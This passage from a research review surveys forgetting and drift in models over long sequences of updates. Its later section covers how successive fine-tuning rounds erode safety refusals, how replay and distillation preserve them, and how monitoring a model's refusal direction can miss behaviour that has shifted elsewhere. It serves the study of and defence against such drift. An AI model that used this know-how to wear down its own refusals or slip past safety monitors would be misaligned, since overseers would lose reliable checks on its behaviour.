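Results on Continual World suggest how fragile such a choice can be. With the same settings, EWC scored 0.66 on the ten tasks in their standard order but 0.46 and 0.48 in two other orders. PackNet scored between 0.82 and 0.87 in all three. Some orders may be harder for EWC, so the tuning may not account for the whole gap. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that reported gains depend strongly on task order, the amount of replay data, and whether the optimizer's state carries over between tasks.

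Some methods set the penalty without seeing future tasks. *Laplace Redux* (2021) used a penalty like Ritter and colleagues' on scrambled digits, but adjusted one of its settings during training according to how well the model as a whole explained the data. This method reached about 96% accuracy after ten tasks. It is uncertain whether it would work as well over fifty.

Separate output layers make forgetting look milder than it would be with a single shared one. Training on a new task leaves the old tasks' layers unchanged, and the network never has to choose between different tasks' outputs. When Wołczyk and colleagues used a single layer and supplied the task label as an input, EWC's forgetting rose from 0.03 to 0.14, and the best λ was ten times smaller. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning* (2019) reports a more extreme case with ten Omniglot alphabets. BGD, a Bayesian method,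 worked with separate output layers but completely forgot earlier alphabets when all 200 characters shared one layer.

A low forgetting score can also occur when a network fails to learn, because it can't lose performance on a task it never learned. In Continual World, an unweighted penalty on distance from the previous weights had the same forgetting score as EWC, 0.02, but its success rate was 0.43 and EWC's was 0.60.

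The best method for five tasks may not be the best for fifty. LwF performed very well for the first five alphabets. When Ritter and colleagues trained a network on five different image datasets, the diagonal penalties reached almost the same average accuracy, 83.0% for separate penalties and 82.7% for a single one. The advantage of the single penalty appeared in the 50-task sequence. The ranking can also depend on the length of each cycle. Schwarz and colleagues found that EWC retained five scrambled digit tasks better than online EWC when the network trained only briefly on each.

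## Long update sequences in language models

Long update sequences are hard to study in language models because each cycle takes a lot of computation and researchers must keep retesting the model on everything it learned before. A few studies have still run a hundred or more updates. Some continue pretraining on new web pages or teach the model batches of facts, and others make thousands of small corrections to individual facts. The results below cover knowledge, task skills and the size of the weights, but not refusals or other safety behaviour.

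### A decade of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) divided Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 monthly snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it once for each of the 113 later months. In the longer runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens.

The study tested two penalties, EWC and distillation (LwF), each of which used the previous month's model as its anchor. It compared them with replay and with a schedule that lowers the peak learning rate from month to month.

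The table shows how much higher or lower each model's perplexity was than that of a reference model trained on all months at once. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The reference model was trained on only half as many tokens as the updated models, so they can outperform it. The last column shows the final model's average accuracy on 22 general tasks.

| Method | Older months | Current month | General tasks |
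|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | +8.5% | −1.1% | 49.6% |
| Distillation | +8.5% | −1.1% | 49.6% |
| EWC | +5.7% | +1.1% | 49.0% |
| Falling learning rate | +6.0% | −0.2% | 48.8% |
| Replay, half of each update | +0.7% | +0.7% | 50.1% |
| Replay and falling learning rate | −0.2% | +1.6% | 49.3% |

Distillation made no difference at the chosen strength, and stronger settings made everything worse. EWC removed about a third of the excess perplexity on older months, but the model learned each new month less well. Lowering the learning rate helped older months almost as much and interfered less with learning new ones. In runs with half as many tokens, EWC interfered less, so neither method is clearly better. This fits the earlier result that taking fewer or smaller steps acts much like a rolling penalty. EWC also needed about 30% more computation in this implementation.

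Replay worked far better than either penalty. Its main drawback is that old data can crowd out new data. When Li and colleagues gave every month seen so far an equal share of each update, less than 1% of the data in the final update was new, and perplexity on the current month averaged 4.5% above the reference.

Tuning for every method used only the first ten months, as it would have to in practice. The best λ for EWC was 10⁷. At 10⁸, the model did worse on old months as well as new ones, presumably because the penalty blocked learning that would have helped with both.

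Most of the forgetting did not appear during the ten-month tuning period. In the shorter runs without a penalty, excess perplexity on older months averaged about 0.2% over the tuning period and 7.5% over the full sequence. Part of the increase arises because web pages written ten years apart differ more than pages written ten months apart. Halving the learning rate did not change the excess over the tuning period but reduced it to 6.4% over the full sequence.

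Remembering old data isn't always useful, because a penalty preserves outdated knowledge along with knowledge that is still correct. EWC lowered perplexity on older mathematics answers from 4.9% above the reference to 1.4% above. But on the current documentation for PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016, it raised perplexity from 0.2% below the reference to 7.1% above.

The models kept their general skills through all 113 updates, even without a penalty. The first month's model scored 48.5% on the general tasks, and the final model trained only on new data scored 49.6%. Each month of web text probably exercised these skills again, much as recurring tasks did in the random-order experiments. The same may be true of many facts, since the models often did best on Wikipedia text years after they had trained on the matching snapshot.

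### A hundred sets of facts

Zhang and colleagues removed most of this natural repetition. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100 sets of questions and answers, with no question in more than one set. One dataset paired random six-character codes with four-character answers, another contained facts about invented people, places and things, and the third contained real questions that the model had failed to answer in five attempts. Each set had 100 questions, except in the dataset of real questions, where each had 50.

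The developers used LoRA with rank 32. In some runs they trained the same LoRA matrices throughout the sequence ("shared LoRA"). In others they merged each task's LoRA update into the main weights and started the next task with new matrices ("merged LoRA"). The table shows the share of all questions that the final model answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Random codes | Invented facts | Real facts |
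|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Online EWC | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| KL penalty towards the previous model | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Replay and merged LoRA | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |
| Replay, merged LoRA and synaptic intelligence | 15.7% | 41.2% | 54.8% |

After plain fine-tuning, the model could answer little beyond the latest set of questions, which makes up 1% of the total. No single remedy helped much. Replay worked best, and it used no stored data. Before each task, the previous model generated 300 examples from a special starting token, and the new model was trained to match the previous model's predictions on them.

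Merging helped mainly when combined with replay. On real facts, merging alone improved on plain fine-tuning by 2.7 percentage points and replay alone by 11.2, but together they improved on it by 46.9. This is likely in part because merging adds capacity. The total change to a weight matrix has a rank of at most 32 with shared LoRA, however many tasks there are, while merging lets each task add up to another 32.

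Weight penalties also helped more when combined with other methods. Synaptic intelligence raised retention by at most 3.4 points over plain fine-tuning. With replay and merging, it raised retention by 8.8 points on invented facts and 6.6 on real ones, but lowered it slightly on random codes. These differences are uncertain, since retention varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 10 points.

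### Online EWC with LoRA

The online EWC run is one of the few tests of EWC on LoRA matrices over a long sequence. It used the normalized Fisher sum without decay, with λ = 1,000. The model kept learning but forgot almost everything, although an undecayed sum might have been expected to stop it from learning after 100 tasks, as happened in the kitchens.

On invented facts, the model trained with online EWC answered 89% of each new set correctly right after training, compared with 96% for plain fine-tuning. By the end it had forgotten nearly all of them, so the penalty was strong enough to interfere with learning but still didn't preserve much. The search for good methods included only one penalty strength λ for online EWC. Another value might have done better, but a higher one would probably have made learning even harder.

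A diagonal penalty may be less suitable for LoRA, which changes the model by adding the product of two matrices. The effect of changing an entry in one matrix therefore depends on the entries in the other. For example, if the product is just 2 × 3, swapping the factors has no effect on the model, but a diagonal penalty still penalizes the change to each factor. A full-sized LoRA addition allows many such swaps, and the stored Fisher values can't represent them.

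Some runs on random codes failed for another reason, or at least more severely. Accuracy right after training averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to merging, which attaches the old importance values to new LoRA matrices. But their results list the run as online EWC alone, so this explanation may not apply. The evidence that merging interferes with synaptic intelligence is clearer but mixed. On random codes, combining the two gave a result 3 points worse than their separate effects would suggest, but the other datasets showed no such effect.

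The search over combinations also included online EWC. It started with 90 candidates and dropped the weaker ones after 10, 20 and 50 tasks. The best combination on every dataset used synaptic intelligence instead. This suggests that synaptic intelligence works better at the strengths tested, but the final experiments didn't include combinations with online EWC, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

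Even the best combinations severely damaged the model's general abilities. The original model averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After training on invented and real facts, the best combinations with merged LoRA averaged 13.0% and 13.4%, respectively. After training on random codes, the average was below 8%. The model did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions even when the researchers read its choice directly from its output probabilities, so the damage went beyond forgetting how to format an answer.

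The penalties were never meant to protect the model's original abilities. Each sum of importance values began with the first new task, so it included nothing from pretraining. The generated examples also started from a token that the model had seen only before the new questions. To protect the original model, a developer would have to estimate importance on its existing skills before training on the new tasks, or add general text to the replay.

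Keeping each task's LoRA matrices separate reduced the damage. O-LoRA freezes the additions from earlier tasks and penalizes overlap with them. In the same combinations, it retained about as many facts as merged LoRA and averaged 26.8% and 28.8% on the general tests. The original weights remain intact, so a developer can restore the original model by removing the additions, but this also removes the new facts. Storage grows with every task.

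### Ten thousand documents

Over a sequence of updates without a penalty, a model can gain knowledge for some time before it starts to lose it. In *Retrievable Gradients*, Su, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on a growing stream of documents, some relevant to the test questions and the rest random. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

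| Documents so far | 2WikiMultihopQA | CWQ | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 27.1 | 43.3 | 21.7 | 30.7 |
| 5,000 | 28.3 | 44.6 | 21.4 | 31.4 |
| 7,500 | 27.4 | 45.7 | 22.5 | 31.9 |
| 10,000 | 20.3 | 45.9 | 17.3 | 27.8 |

Su and colleagues attribute the late decline to accumulated drift in the weights. That is possible, but the table doesn't include drift, and a general decline should have affected CWQ too. All three tests require the model to combine several facts, so it isn't obvious why only two declined. The decline also appears at only one point in the sequence. Extending the run to 20,000 documents would show whether it was the start of a collapse.

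It is also uncertain whether the early updates improved on the original model. In the study's main experiment, the original model averaged 34.2 on the same three tests, higher than any average in the table. But that experiment used 1,000 questions per test and the later ones used 300, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Su and colleagues' own method avoids accumulation. It computes and stores a gradient for each document in advance. When a question arrives, the method finds the three most relevant documents, applies their gradients to the model for that one answer, and restores the weights. Scores rose from 37.7 with 2,500 documents to 44.1 with 10,000. The method requires earlier training on question-answer pairs, which probably accounts for part of its advantage. For a 1-billion-parameter model, each document adds a few hundred kilobytes of storage.

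### Thousands of edits to single facts

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a language model without ordinary fine-tuning. In the common locate-then-edit approach, the developer picks a weight matrix W that seems to hold a fact. W maps a vector k, which represents the fact's subject, to a vector v_old, which leads the model to give the old answer. The developer finds a vector v_new that leads to the new answer and changes W so that it maps k to v_new.

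*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) gives the simplest form of the update:

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + (v_new − v_old)kᵀ/‖k‖²

Each edit makes the smallest change to the latest weights that achieves the desired result, so it has a rolling anchor. The change is also a projection of the kind used in the linear regression theorems, where a shared solution limits total drift. Edits don't have this protection, because the developer computes each target v_new from the model produced by all earlier edits, so the target can move with the model.

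Expanding the square shows what happens to the size of the matrix:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new vector is longer than the old one. If the new vectors had a fixed length, growth would slow as the matrix's outputs approached that length. But if each new vector is longer than its predecessor by some percentage, the growth compounds. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* finds that the expected squared norm grows exponentially with the number of edits, and measured norms fit this pattern.

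Drift can become very large over thousands of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tracked one matrix of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, over 10,000 edits with MEMIT, a widely used editing method. The matrix's norm rose 199-fold, from 105.5 to 20,947. If the growth was exponential throughout, each edit increased the norm by only about 0.05%, and the norm doubled every 1,300 edits.

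Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, explain why this growth does harm. A language model adds each layer's output to a running total. As an edited matrix grows, its layer contributes a larger share of that total and can outweigh the others. This helps the model produce the edited facts, so the editing method tends to increase the matrix's norm. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking".

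Their remedy, ENCORE, limits the growth of the norm and stops optimizing each new fact before the model overfits to it. With both changes, the model took up to 10,000 edits without losing performance on other tasks. This is the strongest result here for a constraint over a long sequence, although early stopping may account for part of it.

Shrinking each edit after computing it seems less promising in theory. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives upper bounds on the norm for methods that ignore earlier edits, methods that penalize interference with them, and methods equivalent to making all edits in one batch. Shrinking the edits doesn't change the growth rate in any of these bounds. Actual growth may still be slower, much as a stronger rolling penalty slowed the one-weight model's drift without capping it.

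The choice of what to protect may also matter. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* protected the directions in which the original matrix has its strongest effects, and tested this on up to 20,000 edits, made in 200 rounds of 100. A comparison of how Llama 3 represented 1,000 factual prompts before and after the edits suggested that this protection helps preserve the overall structure of the model's representations.

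### Gradual, delayed and sudden decline

In the web-page experiments, pages from old months became gradually harder to predict over several years of updates, but they remained far from forgotten. The memorized facts disappeared much faster. Zhang and colleagues define a memory's half-life as the number of later tasks after which accuracy on a memorized set falls below half its initial value. With plain fine-tuning, the half-life was one or two tasks. The best single methods extended it to between 4 and 11 tasks, and the best combinations to between 19 and 44. Accuracy was still falling after that, so these methods delayed forgetting but didn't stop it.

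The difference probably has more to do with the data than with the number of updates. Much of the web stays the same from month to month, so each update retrains the model on many old facts. Training on a new set of random codes does not reinforce the earlier ones. Fine-tuning on user feedback could resemble either case, depending on whether the data keeps including examples of a given ability.

At GPT-J's average growth rate, the norm would be 1.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits, 14 times after 5,000 and 199 times after 10,000. Because this growth is exponential, a developer might see little damage for thousands of edits and then a great deal over the next few thousand, even though the percentage change per edit never increased.

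Benchmark scores could therefore reveal the problem late. The logarithm of the norm rises in a nearly straight line from the start, so a developer can project it forward before the model's answers get worse. A large change in weights doesn't always predict lost abilities, as the comparison of evolution strategies with GRPO showed. But a norm that doubles at regular intervals will eventually make one layer dominate the others, unless the developer limits its growth.

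## Safety behaviour across successive fine-tuning rounds

Developers train most released language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Few researchers have tracked this weakening beyond the first round. The longest sequence described here has five rounds, compared with more than a hundred in the studies of knowledge. Studies usually measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model complies with. Some also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that a model refuses.

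### Five domains with a rolling KL penalty

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score averages three percentages: harmful prompts refused, truthful answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and 100 minus a measure of social bias. With plain LoRA, the score fell from 91.4 to 24.9.

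SafeAnchor combines several safeguards. Before training on the first domain, it computes the Fisher information of the LoRA weights on 500 safety examples, which pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. About eight directions account for 90% of the Fisher information in each layer. During training, SafeAnchor removes the part of the task's gradient that lies along those directions, though less strictly in layers where the Fisher values are small. A KL penalty on the safety examples also keeps the model close to the previous checkpoint. After each domain, SafeAnchor tests refusals on 200 prompts and retrains briefly on the safety examples if the refusal rate is more than 5% below the original model's. It then recomputes the protected directions and merges them with the old ones.

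| After training on | Plain LoRA | Points lost | Share lost | SafeAnchor | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 91.4 | – | – | 91.4 | – | – |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 14.3% | 89.8 | 1.6 | 1.8% |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 21.5% | 87.1 | 2.7 | 3.0% |
| Code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 29.1% | 85.2 | 1.9 | 2.2% |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 25.0% | 83.4 | 1.8 | 2.1% |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 23.9% | 81.6 | 1.8 | 2.2% |

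SafeAnchor greatly slows the decline, but the score still falls by about two points per domain, as one might expect with a rolling anchor. Guo and colleagues didn't test the KL penalty with the original model as its anchor, so their results don't establish whether the rolling anchor causes the decline.

The KL penalty also contributed little. After three domains, removing the protected part of the gradient raised the score from 43.6 to 82.4, the KL penalty added 1.3 points, and the brief retraining added 1.5. The remaining decline could come from the directions outside the protected 90%, from the layers with looser protection, or from old directions that the developer discards when merging. Recomputing the directions after each domain makes them depend partly on a model that has already drifted, but over three domains it raised the score from 80.1 to 85.2.

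The test that triggers retraining uses the original model as a fixed reference, but it doesn't cover truthfulness or bias. After five domains, the three components of the safety score had lost a combined 29 points. If refusals stayed within the 5% limit, they account for at most five of those points, and truthfulness and bias account for the rest.

Five rounds of data are too few to predict SafeAnchor's score after fifty. A loss of two points per round would bring the score to zero by about round 47, whereas a loss of 2.2% per round would leave it at 29 after fifty rounds. Both rates fit the data about equally well.

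The decline with plain LoRA is surprisingly large. Even a complete loss of refusals could lower the average by only 33 points, but the average fell by 66.5, so the truthfulness and bias scores must have fallen by about 50 points each on average. In Elcock and colleagues' study of other models, one round of ordinary fine-tuning shifted alignment scores by only about five points on average. The ranking of the methods may well hold elsewhere, but the absolute losses need independent confirmation.

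### Whether the damage accelerates

Guo and colleagues interpret the plain LoRA scores as evidence that safety losses compound. The loss per domain does grow over the first three domains, both in points and proportionally. It then shrinks on both measures, which they attribute to refusals approaching a floor.

The same pattern can arise without acceleration. In the earlier section on KL penalties, a constant reward added the same amount to a behaviour's log-odds in every cycle, and the behaviour's share changed fastest near 50%. If we treat the safety score as a probability, which is only a rough approximation, the five domains lowered its log-odds by 1.08, 0.81, 0.73, 0.46 and 0.38. On this scale, each domain did less damage than the one before.

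Law and code may also be more damaging than medicine. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of the first three domains, and plain LoRA ended between 40.5 and 44.9. But they report only the final scores for these runs, so it's unclear how much damage law or code would do in the first round.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) offer a cleaner test in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* because they report every checkpoint for all six orders of three tasks. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to complete Python code, summarize German news and answer science questions. Each task comes first, second and third equally often, so averaging over the orders removes differences between tasks from the comparison between rounds.

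| Average attack success rate | Original | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

The first task weakened safety the most in both models. For Llama 3, it raised the attack success rate by 17.4 points, while the second and third tasks added 6.5 and 3.8. Every sequence ended with a higher attack success rate than the original model's. The loss of safety slowed on average, but three rounds are too few to show whether it would have levelled off.

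Safety can also degrade when the task stays the same. Fine-tuning on three successive batches of Python code, with a third as much data in total, raised the attack success rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 points for Llama 3.

### The effect of the last task

The final attack success rate depended heavily on which task came last.

| Last task | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |
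| German summaries | 68.2% | 30.9% |
| Python code | 62.5% | 22.1% |

The same task could do more or less damage depending on the training before it. Fine-tuning on science questions raised Llama 3's attack success rate by 4.6 points when they came first, but by 12.9 and 21.7 points in the two runs where they came last. Mistral showed the opposite pattern, with a rise of 13.3 points when they came first and 3.7 and 8.4 points when they came last.

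Fine-tuning on code lowered the attack success rate in all four runs where it came last, in one case from 72.9% to 57.9%. A round of harmless data can therefore partly reverse earlier damage, at least by this measure. But the rate counts only answers that a judging model classifies as harmful, so it can also fall if a model gives useless answers instead of refusing. A developer who tests only the final checkpoint could mistake the effect of the last task for the effect of the whole sequence.

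### Distillation from the original model and replay of refusals

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested two ways of preventing the damage. Both add the same 500 safety examples to each round, 350 with harmful prompts and 150 with harmless ones. In supervised replay, the model trains on the refusals and helpful answers in these examples. In distillation, it learns to match the original model's logits for those same responses, so the original serves as a fixed reference on the selected prompts.

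The table gives averages over three of the task orders. Over-refusal is measured on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often misclassify as harmful.

| | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama 3: attack success | Llama 3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Task data only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
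| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Distillation kept both models close to where they started. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful prompts, and Llama 3 still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Supervised replay cut compliance with harmful prompts to about 1% in both models, but Mistral also refused two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. On an easier set of harmless prompts, replay raised Llama 3's refusals from 4.8% to 24.9%, while distillation left them nearly unchanged at 4.5%.

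The balance of harmful and harmless prompts also matters. In two of Mistral's task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the combined method with equal numbers of each. Over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, and attack success rose by 1 to 6.

Neither method noticeably reduced how much the models learned. Mistral's code-completion score rose from 9.8 to about 54 with or without the safety examples. The fixed anchor applied only to prompts where the developer wanted the original behaviour, so it hardly restricted learning on the new tasks. It still worked after three rounds, though it can't improve original behaviour that was poor.

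The fixed anchor may explain the difference from SafeAnchor's steady decline, but so may the differences in models, tasks and safety scores. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test distillation from the latest checkpoint. Comparing it with distillation from the fixed anchor, using the same 500 examples over a longer sequence, would separate the two explanations.

### Why penalties give mixed results

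A fixed anchor had almost no effect in another experiment. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three models successively on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the checkpoints after each task.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
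|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty towards the original model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selected training examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The comparison includes only one KL result per model, and a stronger penalty might have worked better. Elcock and colleagues found that the penalty's strength clearly mattered within a single round. Without a penalty, 32 of their 112 alignment measurements shifted clearly from the original. The number was 33 with β at 0.05, 27 at 0.1 and 13 at 0.5.

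The choice of prompts used to compute the KL penalty may also matter, since the penalty constrains answers to other prompts only indirectly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied their penalty directly to safety examples.

Regularization can sometimes preserve refusals without using safety examples. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it once on another task. After training on mathematics problems, the model's attack success rate was 66.0% with plain fine-tuning and 0.5% with distillation on stored safety examples. It was 2.7% with LwF, which used no safety examples and, in this version, kept the model's internal representations of the new task's prompts close to those of the earlier model. But when a fifth of the training examples were harmful, the rate rose to 55.6% with LwF and only to 3.5% with distillation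 on safety examples.

These results cover only the first round, when fixed and rolling anchors are identical, so they can't distinguish the two. They do show that a penalty can prevent most of the initial damage.

EWC is less consistent. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, it only lowered the attack success rate from 66.0% to 44.8% after mathematics training. After code training, it lowered the rate from 46.4% to 8.7% but cut the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%. In SafeAnchor's three-domain comparison, EWC ended with a safety score of 52.1, against 43.6 for plain LoRA, so it prevented about 18% of the loss. Bach and colleagues found a large benefit for Qwen2.5 and a small one for Llama 3.1. On HarmBench, a second set of harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%).

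One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues recomputed the Fisher values for each domain. If they used the domain's own data, EWC would have protected the model's knowledge of medicine and law but not its refusals, much as the penalties in the experiments with a hundred sets of facts did not protect general skills.

### Which examples do the damage

Bach and colleagues' own method removes training examples instead of penalizing change. They compute each example's gradient and keep the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. Gradients are large where the model's usual answer differs most from the target. Bach and colleagues found that large gradients came mainly from short-answer tasks, because models with safety training tend to give long answers.

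In a single round on general instructions, training on the fifth of examples with the largest gradients raised Qwen2.5's attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%. A random fifth raised it to 12.7%, and examples with medium-sized gradients raised it to 5.8%. In the four-task sequence, limiting the size of each gradient gave an average attack success rate of 31.2%. This helped much less than removing the high-gradient examples, so the content of the updates seems to matter more than their size.

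Training on very short answers might help explain why science questions did so much damage to Llama 3 when they came last, but it can't be the whole explanation. Alssum and colleagues found that classifying the sentiment of film reviews, which also requires very short answers, raised the attack success rate only to 6.2%, far less than mathematics did.

The method adds about 51% to the computation, and medium-sized gradients still cause some damage. Selecting the smallest gradients preserved refusals better but reduced task scores by one to two points. No one has tested whether this kind of selection keeps working over dozens of rounds.

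### The geometry of refusal

Several researchers explain fragile refusals by the model's position in weight space. In 2024, ShengYun Peng and colleagues proposed that a safety-trained model sits in a "safety basin", and Bach and colleagues build on this proposal. Researchers map the basin by adding random changes of increasing size to the weights and testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The attack success rate stays low for small changes, then rises abruptly at the edge of the basin.

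Fine-tuning can bring a model closer to this edge before its refusals fail. Bach and colleagues measured the safety margin of Qwen2.5, averaged over 100 random directions. It fell from 78.5 to 48.8 after training on the examples with the largest gradients, and to 65.5 after training on those with medium gradients. If the edge is steep, a model could pass every refusal test for many rounds of fine-tuning and then fail quickly.

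The sequences above don't show such a sudden failure. Refusals fell substantially in the first round and usually continued to weaken. Random changes to the weights may be a poor guide to the directions training takes. The edge could also lie at a different place for each prompt, in which case the average over hundreds of prompts would change gradually.

A second account concerns a model's internal activations. Researchers subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They call the result the refusal direction because removing it from the activations often makes a model stop refusing. A developer might hope to preserve safety by preserving this direction.

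Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that measuring how far the refusal direction has rotated doesn't work as a general test of whether a model still refuses harmful prompts. After distillation, Mistral's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.976 with the original, but the model complied with 46.7% of harmful prompts. After supervised replay, the cosine was 0.718 and the model complied with 1.0%. Plain fine-tuning rotated the direction about as much as replay did, with a cosine of 0.737, but the model complied with 69.6%.

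In Llama 3, refusal also depended much less on this direction after replay than after distillation. Removing the direction eliminated 6% of refusals after replay and 71% after distillation. Refusal may have moved to another direction or layer. After replay, a developer who monitored only the original direction would miss most of the behaviour.

Elcock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between changes in refusal and changes in the distance between the two average activations, which seems to contradict this. However, they measured the length of the difference rather than its rotation, and none of their training data taught refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's figures for plain fine-tuning of Mistral fit the correlation, since the length shrank to 72% of the original and refusals became rarer. With replay, the length still shrank, to 84%, but refusals became more common. A shorter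 difference may be a useful warning when refusals weaken as a side effect of training, but it is unreliable when training targets refusals directly.

Output drift has a similar limitation. Within each model family, Bach and colleagues' single-round models with a larger KL divergence from the original tended to have a higher attack success rate, but this relationship did not hold across families. Llama 3.1 complied with 15.1% of harmful prompts at a divergence of 0.14 nats, while Qwen2.5 complied with 5.8% at 0.17 nats.

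### Refusal as a measure of values

Refusal is easy to test, but it is only a small part of what developers want to preserve. A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, including harmless ones. Fine-tuning on task data alone lowered Llama 3's over-refusal from 72.4% to 11.1%, so some of the apparent loss of safety was probably a reduction in excessive caution.

A model's other values don't necessarily change along with its refusals. In Bach and colleagues' sequences, the method with the lowest average attack success rate cut Qwen2.5's rate by 26.5 points compared with plain fine-tuning, but raised its TruthfulQA score by only 4.3 points. Elcock and colleagues compared 60 combinations of model and alignment measure after one round and found 28 improvements, 30 declines and two with no change. Refusals, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) and expressed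 interest in power can change by different amounts or even in opposite directions. The multi-round studies rarely track such values separately.

All the multi-round experiments here used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning may cause less drift. In Elcock and colleagues' single-round comparison, alignment scores moved by an average of 1.5 points with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, compared with 5.0 points with supervised fine-tuning. But programs checked the answers in those tasks, and a reward based on user approval could directly train the model to refuse less.

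The tests also use mostly fixed prompts and automated judges. The judges could make different mistakes when a model refuses politely than when it answers with irrelevant code. Fixed prompts may miss attacks by determined users, who adapt their prompts. After fine-tuning on three domains, Guo and colleagues added text optimized to defeat refusals. SafeAnchor's model then refused 78.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 54.6% for the next best method and 31.2% for plain LoRA.

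Small losses are hard to detect even on fixed prompts. For a model that refuses about 90% of harmful requests, a 200-prompt test has a standard error of about two percentage points, so it can't reliably detect a two-point drop between releases.
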